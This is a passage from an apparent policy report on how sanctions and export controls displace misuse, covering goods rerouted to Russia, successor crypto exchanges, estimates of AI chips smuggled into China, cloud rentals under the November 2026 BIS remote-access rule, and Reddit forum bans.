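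Brokers in third countries are also hard to catch. Grunewald and Fist point out that setting up a front company takes hours or days, while proving what it did can take years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, had about $55 million for enforcement in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### Goods rerouted to Russia

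Trade with Russia is the best-documented case of this kind of displacement because customs records track it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU restricted exports to Russia in about 2,200 product categories, from semiconductors to ski suits. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examines whether these goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods move between the four countries with few border checks.

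The researchers compared monthly exports from the EU and the UK before and after the sanctions. An economic boom in Armenia could raise exports without any evasion, so they also compared sanctioned goods with other goods, and the three neighbours with the rest of the world. For example, if exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia triple while exports of other goods to Armenia double, sanctioned goods have grown by a factor of 1.5 relative to the others. If the same ratio for the rest of the world is 1.2, dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, which means unexplained growth of 25 percent.

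Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by roughly 20 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods, depending on the type. The two groups had followed similar trends until the war. This estimate probably understates the rerouting, because many Western companies also stopped selling unsanctioned goods to Russia, and some of those goods may have been rerouted too. The new routes took only two to four months to emerge.

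Many of the goods never reached the neighbours. An importing country normally records about as much as the exporting country reports sending. For one group of engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95 percent of recorded exports in 2021 to 17 percent in 2022. Chupilkin and colleagues infer that the missing goods stayed in Russia when they were supposedly only passing through, and estimate that such goods made up about half of the extra trade. They found no similar gap in the EU's trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union.

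The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia in February 2023. The amount of dual-use goods going missing then declined relative to other goods, though some still disappeared. Rerouting was also weaker for products whose buyers usually need a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. Banks have to check the customers who use these letters, so they act as a second chokepoint. Governments of neighbouring countries had less reason to help enforce the sanctions, because the extra trade in 2022 was equivalent to 8 to 11 percent of GDP in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic.

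Even so, the increase in exports to the three neighbours was less than 10 percent of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. The share varied widely between products. For more than 450 product categories, the increase was over half the fall in direct exports, and for portable computers it exceeded the fall.

That 10 percent covers only one route. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used Russian customs records to study goods arriving from outside the customs union. Traders in neutral places such as Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers made up for another 23 to 40 percent of the loss by switching to brands from neutral countries.

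*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) counted Russia's imports from all countries. When a country banned exports of a product to Russia, Russia's imports of that product from that country fell by 60 percent relative to imports that remained legal. But Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by only 31 percent, so other suppliers and routes replaced about half of the lost imports. As with the age checks on pornography sites, the estimate of displacement depends on how many destinations the researchers include.

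### What the sanctions cost Russia

Sanctions can do damage even if half the lost trade comes back, because the replacements may be worse or more expensive. *Decision to leave* estimates that Western-branded goods cost Russian importers about 25 percent more than they otherwise would have, judging by the prices of neutral brands. Those goods made up about 35 percent of Russia's imports. On these figures, about 7 of every 100 roubles that Russia spent on imports paid for this markup.

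Production also fell. Egorov and colleagues compared Russian firms that had imported the sanctioned goods before the war with firms in the same industries that had not. The exposed firms' revenue fell by 14 percent relative to the others, and the drop was still about as large in 2023. In science and technology, the drop was about 20 percent. These results also help account for smuggled goods, which don't appear in customs data. If the firms had secretly obtained everything they needed, their output should not have fallen this much.

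The sanctions did much less to keep weapons parts out of Russia. Russia's imports of the critical components it uses directly in weapons did not fall, and its imports of these components from friendly countries increased. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply for a third of all sanctioned products but for two-thirds of the strategic ones. The route through Central Asia was still in use in 2025, when shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased, according to a study summarised in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

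One likely reason is that weapons makers get chips first. An army will outbid a furniture factory for the same chip and can ask the state to help find it. A missile also needs only a few chips, so a small flow of smuggled parts can supply many missiles.

### Successors to closed financial services

Evaders also need a way to pay, and payment services can reappear faster than trade routes. Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating for almost three years after the US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022. It processed at least $96 billion in transactions between April 2019 and March 2025, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025), which seized its web domains and froze some of its assets that month. CyberScoop reported that Garantex then moved its operations and funds to a new exchange, Grinex, which went on to handle billions of dollars.

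Much of Grinex's business was in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble that a Russian company launched in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025. DL News' *How crypto exchange Grinex shuttering poses ‘serious damage’ to Russian shadow financial* put Grinex's A7A5 volume in 2025 at nearly $100 billion. Garantex had taken six years to process about that much, but this doesn't show that evasion rose sixfold, because transaction volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, and traders may have passed A7A5 back and forth more often.

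Governments responded by sanctioning the whole network. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* reports that the US sanctioned Grinex, along with the coin's issuer and related companies, in August 2025, and that the EU banned all A7A5 transactions in October. Grinex stopped operating in April 2026, blaming a cyberattack that it said had cost it about $13 million. By July, average daily A7A5 volume was 96 percent below its peak of a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics firm Elliptic reported in 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026).

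Sanctions probably caused part of that collapse, since the peak came just before the American sanctions. But Russia's central bank had also made it harder to buy the coin with a bank card. The 96 percent fall also isn't necessarily a net reduction, because former users may have moved to other coins and exchanges. The EU and Britain apparently suspected that some had. In April and May 2026 the EU banned trade in another rouble stablecoin, and Britain sanctioned four more exchanges.

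A second case concerns escrow markets, where an intermediary holds deposits from sellers and uses them to compensate buyers who don't get what they paid for. Huione Guarantee ran such a market on the messaging app Telegram, where merchants sold stolen data and money-laundering services to scammers. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* traces what happened after Telegram banned thousands of its channels in May 2025:

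| Market | Transactions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | At least $31 billion | Closed after the ban and sent merchants to Tudou, which it partly owned |
| Tudou Guarantee | A further $14.6 billion | Closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police |
| Xinbi Guarantee | $21 billion so far | Opened new channels after the ban and now handles $35 million a day |

TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that money flowing into Xinbi nearly doubled after the ban, to $8.9 billion, while Huione's business fell by almost 100 percent. The second closure, Tudou's, may have achieved more. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market* cites an Elliptic analysis that found Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month while Tudou was still open. Xinbi's $35 million a day comes to just over $1 billion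 a month. Some of the difference may have gone to the dozens of smaller markets, which these figures leave out.

Xinbi's growth is weak evidence that banning such markets from Telegram can't work, because Telegram stopped enforcing its ban. Asked why it had left the new channels open, Telegram said it no longer prohibited such markets, which in its view help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. All three markets depended on Telegram and on Tether, the company whose stablecoin they used for payments. RUSI therefore wants regulators to require these two companies to act, rather than pursue one market after another.

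### How many chips reached China?

AI chips should be harder to replace than an exchange or a chat channel. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, and the US has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022. The US tightened the rules a year later and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power. That share covers only chips that physically entered China, not those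 that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI separately estimated how many left the legal supply chain and how many were sold to buyers in China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first step, diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. In its model, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of these missing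 chips went to China.

Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had escaped notice. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists detected 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate is that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged ones really reached China. With that 130,000 held fixed, the total would be 1.3 million if they had detected only 10 percent and about 160,000 if they had detected 80 percent.

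The 25 percent figure comes mainly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, not from data on chips. Epoch AI argues that detection should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but investigators first have to catch the smuggler, and they may find large schemes more easily than small ones. Two huge cases dominate the list, so one more discovery of that size could change the total considerably.

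The second estimate is based on resale in China, where selling the restricted chips is legal, so dealers advertise them and reporters can count the dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, which it put at between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each would make a total of 150,000. Sales per dealer are very uncertain, with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and some advertisements may be fake. Epoch AI also added an allowance for chips that buyers obtain without a dealer.

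| Evidence | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, so an extreme value in one was usually averaged with a moderate value in the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. Both estimates draw on some of the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

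Two earlier estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. Grunewald and Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their figure to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to H100-equivalents:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
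|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were new and powerful. It also estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined computing power tripled. The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. All three could share a mistake about the number of dealers or how much each one sells.

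### Do smuggled chips defeat the controls?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smuggling undermines them and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. If this is right, Chinese companies should be able to get as many smuggled chips as they want, quickly and for little more than the legal price, and Chinese models should keep up with American ones.

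Supporters of the controls can accept that smuggling is extensive and still call the policy a success, because they think it is meant to make chips more expensive, slower to arrive and scarcer, as sanctions did with many of Russia's imports. If they are right, chips in China should keep selling at a markup, the country should have much less computing power than it would otherwise have, and its models should stay behind.

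The evidence on how much smuggling raises chip prices and delays delivery is mixed. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost only slightly more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers in 2024 waited weeks rather than months. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. The two estimates may differ partly because they compare resale prices with different baselines. Markups also varied between deals, with servers worth about $50 million selling for $103 million in one, while the price in another rose only from $180 million to $230 million.

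Even a doubled price may not put off many buyers, because in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI as the best one Nvidia could legally sell in China. The markup goes to the smugglers, so a control that raises prices without stopping the trade gives them more money to spend on evading it. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported cases exceeded BIS's enforcement budget for 2024.

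The quantities fit the second view better. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about as much as the American company xAI had at the time. If that is a third of China's total, China had roughly 9 percent, including the smuggled chips.

Nobody knows how many chips China would have acquired without the controls, so the share of the loss that smuggling made up for is uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. If it would otherwise have had 4 million, the controls reduced its supply by 2.8 million and smuggling replaced about a quarter of that. If it would have had only 2.5 million, smuggling replaced half the loss. The controls would have had no effect on quantity only if China had wanted fewer than 2 million, which seems unlikely when American companies were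 buying as many chips as they could get.

There is some direct evidence that buyers turn to smuggled chips when they can't buy legal ones. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the US was restricting Nvidia's H20. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted that restriction. But the most popular smuggled chip was Nvidia's far more powerful B200, which some buyers would probably have wanted even if they could have bought the H20 legally.

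Both sides cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models impressed the industry in early 2025. Chatham House treats its success as evidence that good engineering can overcome a shortage of chips, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which was legal to export to China until October 2023 and only 10 to 30 percent slower than the chips available elsewhere. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

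More recent models give the second view less support. On AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the leading closed ones by less in mid-2026 than for most of 2025. If the controls were steadily holding Chinese developers back, the gap should have grown. But without the controls, it might have closed completely.

Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. Grunewald and Fist say they are meant to target military and intelligence projects, whereas Chatham House says they are meant to slow Chinese AI in general. A military project that needs 2,400 chips can apparently get them, since an electrical appliance maker did. A company that wants several hundred thousand of the newest chips for a single model would need a large share of all the chips smugglers brought in over two years. The controls are therefore weakest against small, urgent military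 needs and strongest against the largest commercial ones, much as sanctions reduced Russian industrial output without reducing imports of weapons parts.

Cost and delay are reasonable aims, but supporters should state in advance how much of each would be enough. Almost any ban that people try to evade raises the price somewhat, so without a threshold supporters could call every control a success. They would also need better data. Grunewald and Fist propose software that lets a chip's owner prove it is not in China, and a bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places. Regular checks on chips sold abroad would show how many had gone missing, so Epoch AI would no longer have to borrow its detection rate from research on tax evasion.

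## Can cloud providers keep out banned customers?

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia's best chips in another country instead of smuggling them in. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. Tencent's B200s have the processing speed of about 34,000 H100s, or 5 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

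At least some of this demand moved because of the export controls. The United States put iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company, on its trade blacklist in 2019. According to ForkLog's *Media*, employees later told the Financial Times that iFlytek couldn't buy Nvidia's A100 chips, so it rented them at a high price. But some renting would have happened anyway. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has many users in Southeast Asia and would probably want computers near them even without the controls. Nobody seems to have estimated how much Chinese companies would rent abroad if they could buy the same chips at home.

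A customer who rents chips instead of smuggling them needs no middleman to get servers across a border, and the data centre's staff keep the machines running. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that can't import chips. As Tan notes, a weapon that has to process data on the spot still needs its own chips. But a developer can train a model on rented chips and then download it.

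### Why renting was not an export

American export law was built around goods that cross borders. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives the results of a calculation, but the chip stays in Malaysia. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), said that export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

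In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is based. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre.

Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that some Chinese companies had also rented, or tried to rent, chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries because the US government has more power to gather intelligence at home. BIS could have restricted renting in those countries by attaching conditions to its chip licences. It has much less power over data centres in the United States, because an American company that buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Texas hasn't exported anything.

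### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close both routes. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a larger China package, but it stalled in the Senate. The House then passed a revised version 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

The bill would treat remote access to computing power as an export. BIS could then require licences for it and penalise cloud companies that break the rules, whether they operate in the United States or abroad. BIS would have to write regulations before any rental was banned. Tan points out that the power to write them could itself be useful in negotiations with China.

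*The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (The Next Web) reported that the revised bill was still waiting for the Senate this summer, when BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips. BIS had already acted without waiting for Congress by November, when *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

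### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new licence requirements for advanced chips:

- Anywhere in the world, a company needs a licence to export the chips or pass them on if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
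- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer is American. BIS considers the risk of smuggling high in these five countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips total roughly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's total about 45 times.

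The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between them. It also covers changes of use, so a Thai company that buys chips to serve local banks needs a licence if it later wants to rent them to Alibaba.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat is the main source of the rule's power abroad. A Malaysian operator may have no office or assets in the United States, but it will want Nvidia's next chips. An operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips has less to fear.

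The rule is aimed at foreign data centres, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips in the United States, a gap the bill would close. Tan warned in May that restricting only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States.

### Early signs

Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips before the rule existed because they feared new restrictions, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 12 November 2026). This makes early November a poor baseline for measuring the rule's effect.

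Later that month, some capacity became available again. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power, as saying that Asian data centres with Chinese customers were trying to sell spare capacity in the United States. According to the company's index, the hourly price of renting a B300, Nvidia's top chip, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but part of it may have come before the rule was published. The price was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, and buyers of new B300s were waiting 26 to 40 weeks for delivery.

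Stan also reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. A jump in that price after the rule took effect would suggest that some renters had turned to smuggled chips, but a single price can't show whether there was a jump.

Malaysia has so far cooperated. It told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that it also advised operators not to serve seven companies on the US blacklist. BIS needs the help, because in 2024 it had only one officer for the whole region. But Malaysia has a lot to lose. Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

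Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, usually leaves about six months between major models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That loss hasn't happened, but the forecast suggests that Moonshot couldn't easily replace rented chips with smuggled or Chinese ones, and that displacement would therefore be incomplete.

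Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of the newspaper's sources said the delay came partly from American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is about a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5 and, according to the company, performs as well as much larger models.

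Delays like these could also affect misuse. The open-weight models that a banned hacker might download come largely from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would help defenders against cyberattacks a little, as the existing lag behind closed models does, but it wouldn't help the targets of fake nudes.

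### What a cloud company can check

For the rule to work, data centres and the companies that supply them have to know who is using the chips. Six kinds of check can help:

| Check | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the named customer is on a banned list | The account is stolen, or belongs to a front company |
| Ownership | Whether a banned company controls the customer | A chain of shell companies hides the owner |
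| Payment | Which account or card paid | A reseller pays with its own money, and a thief with the victim's |
| Location | Roughly where the user is connecting from | A VPN hides the location, or the banned company has staff abroad |
| Scale | How many chips the customer uses | The customer divides its work between providers |
| Pattern of use | Whether the chips seem to be training a model or answering requests | A lawful customer's work looks the same |

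Ownership is especially important for the November rule, which depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is, but it can be hard to trace. For example, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web summarised, Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips Epoch AI tried to count. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a shell company in Singapore, which was controlled by a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owned. A provider that checked only the name on the contract would have found a Singaporean customer.

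Still, a customer who rents thousands of chips for several years leaves more traces than one who opens an account with a credit card, because the two sides negotiate a contract and their engineers have to work together. The larger the deal, the harder it is to believe that the provider didn't know who the customer was. American export law also treats a company as knowing something if it was aware that it was very likely true and deliberately ignored it, so not asking is a poor defence.

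Resellers make all of these checks harder. A large data centre operator may rent chips to a smaller cloud company, which rents them to a software firm, which sells access to the public. Each company knows its own customer, but perhaps none knows the whole chain. The operator can make the smaller company promise to check its customers, but it then relies on a company that loses money whenever it turns a customer away.

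Tan points out that a developer could also spread its training across several clusters to hide the total size. This slows training, because chips that train one model together constantly exchange results, and long distances delay those exchanges. The rule covers linked data centres when one operator runs all the sites. If unrelated providers run them, each may see only a modest customer unless they compare records.

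Cloud companies have the technical ability to examine what customers run, which would tell them more, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. They can still see how customers use chips without reading any data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' day. These patterns can help companies identify an AI developer that claims to be running an online shop. Companies can't use them to tell a banned developer from a permitted one, or a nudify tool from an ordinary photo editor.

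### Five years of identity rules

In January 2021, before the chip controls began, Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The main concern was foreign hackers who rented American servers. The department published a draft rule three years later, which would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Joe Biden's administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule.

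That month, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, explains that for some purchases, buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not pass on the chips to other countries, including by renting out access. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule repealed most of it.

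Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition for selling certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. The Federal Register (2026) notice requires the buyer to screen customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

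These duties apply to particular chips that a company exports under a particular licence, so they don't oblige a cloud company to identify a fraudster who rents one older chip for a weekend. The Remote Access Security Act could lead to wider checks, but BIS already struggles to police shipments of hardware. Tan expects the work to fall mainly on the cloud companies, which would raise their costs.

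### Why a threshold misses fraud and fake nudes

The November rule's threshold works for one kind of customer because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing. Suppose it takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is:

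10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

That is 42 times the threshold. A developer who stayed just below the threshold, with 760 H100s, would need more than ten years.

Suppose a nudify service makes a million pictures a month and each takes an H100 five seconds. One chip would need about 58 days, so two could do it within the month. A gang that wants a million scam emails of 150 words each needs even less computing power. If a small open-weight model on one H100 writes 500 words a second while handling many requests at once, the job takes about three and a half days. Even at the rental price of a B300, a much better chip than the gang needs, the emails would cost about $600.

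| Customer | H100s needed | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer training a leading model in 90 days | 32,000 | 42 times as much |
| Gang running GLM-5.2 at full size | 24 | 3 percent |
| Nudify service making a million pictures a month | 2 | 0.3 percent |
| Gang writing a million scam emails a month | 1 | 0.1 percent |

The assumptions are rough, but even if each picture took ten times as long, the nudify service would need only about 20 chips, still far below the threshold. To catch it by size, BIS would have to lower the threshold to a few chips, which would also catch university laboratories and thousands of small companies. Even then, the rule would miss a pupil who makes fakes on a home computer. It also applies only to customers from certain countries, so a gang based in Spain could rent any number of chips.

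Some developers fall in between because they train good models with fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster would have been 2.7 times the threshold. With 760 similar chips, the same training would have taken about five months instead of two, so the threshold would have delayed a model like V3 but not prevented it.

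One argument Tan notes against cloud controls is that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. That is probably true of the very largest models, but INF Tech had more chips than DeepSeek used for V3, and they were considerably faster.

### Watching customers or refusing them

Tan also sets out a case for leaving cloud access open. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer may reveal what it is working on if it rents chips from one of them, but not if it uses smuggled chips. The provider can also cut off access to rented chips, which gives the US government leverage. Tan adds that the government can use this threat only once, and that using it too early would encourage China to make its own chips sooner.

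Supporters of cloud controls reply that banning the sale of a chip makes little sense if the buyer can rent it. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. A developer that trains a model on rented chips can download it and keep it even after losing access to the chips. The threat of losing access therefore works only on developers who need more computing power for their next model, although the reports about Moonshot suggest that a shortage of computing power can be a serious constraint.

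The argument about visibility seems weakest for the foreign data centres where most of the known renting took place. If Tan is right, Chinese companies chose them partly because the US government could see less there. BIS's enforcement staff began mapping these arrangements only in the summer of 2026, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. Intelligence agencies may have known more, but BIS, which enforces the controls, evidently lacked a clear picture despite years of open access.

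The case for watching is stronger for data centres in the United States. If the November rule leads Chinese companies to rent chips there, the government will be able to see more of what they do and cut them off at short notice. This would be a better result for anyone who mainly wants to know what Chinese developers are building than for anyone who wants to slow Chinese AI, because the companies would still have the computing power.

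BIS could grant a foreign data centre a licence on condition that it names its Chinese customers and reports how much computing power each one uses. It already requires similar lists of remote users for the H200 chip. If BIS rejects nearly every application, the rule will in effect be a ban, and Chinese developers will have more reason to turn to smugglers or Chinese chips.

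## Is misuse that moves more harmful or harder to see?

If Chinese developers replace rented chips with smuggled ones, they may have less computing power, but the United States may also know less about how they use it. Bans on other kinds of misuse can involve the same trade-off. A ban can reduce the amount of misuse and still increase the harm, because the people who follow a banned activity to a new place are often its most committed participants, and the new place may have no moderators, no logs and nobody to complain to.

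### Counting harm instead of acts

The net reduction treats every act of misuse as equal. To estimate harm instead, an evaluator can weight each displaced act by its relative harm, meaning how harmful it is compared with the same act in the old channel:

harm after the control = acts that stay + (acts that move × relative harm)

Suppose a platform has 100 abusive acts a month, each causing one unit of harm. After a ban, only 40 remain, all on another site. If each is now three times as harmful, the total is 40 × 3 = 120 units, so harm has risen by 20 percent even though 60 percent of the acts have stopped. If each is only one and a half times as harmful, the total is 60, and harm has fallen by 40 percent. Total harm stays the same if each remaining act is 100/40, or 2.5, times as harmful.

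When some misusers get around the rules and stay on the old platform, the misuse that moves has to be even more harmful to cancel out the benefit of enforcement. If 30 of the remaining 40 acts stay and only 10 move, those 10 would have to be more than seven times as harmful.

Comparing averages can overstate relative harm. Suppose the 100 acts were 60 insults with a harm of 1 each and 40 threats with a harm of 3 each, or 180 in total. A ban stops the insults, and the threats continue unchanged on another site. Average harm per act is 3 on the new site, up from 1.8 on the old one, even though total harm has fallen to 120 and the ban has made nobody worse. To tell whether a ban made people worse or only stopped the milder acts, researchers need to follow the same people from one site to the other.

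### Bans within Reddit

The best evidence comes from online communities that platforms banned for hateful or abusive posts. In 2015 Reddit closed two of its forums, a racist one and r/fatpeoplehate, where members mocked overweight people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compared members of both with similar users of other forums. About 21 percent of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, twice the share in the comparison group. The ban did not significantly change how much the remaining members posted, but their use of hate words fell by at least 80 percent. Hate words did not rise significantly in the forums that many of them moved to.

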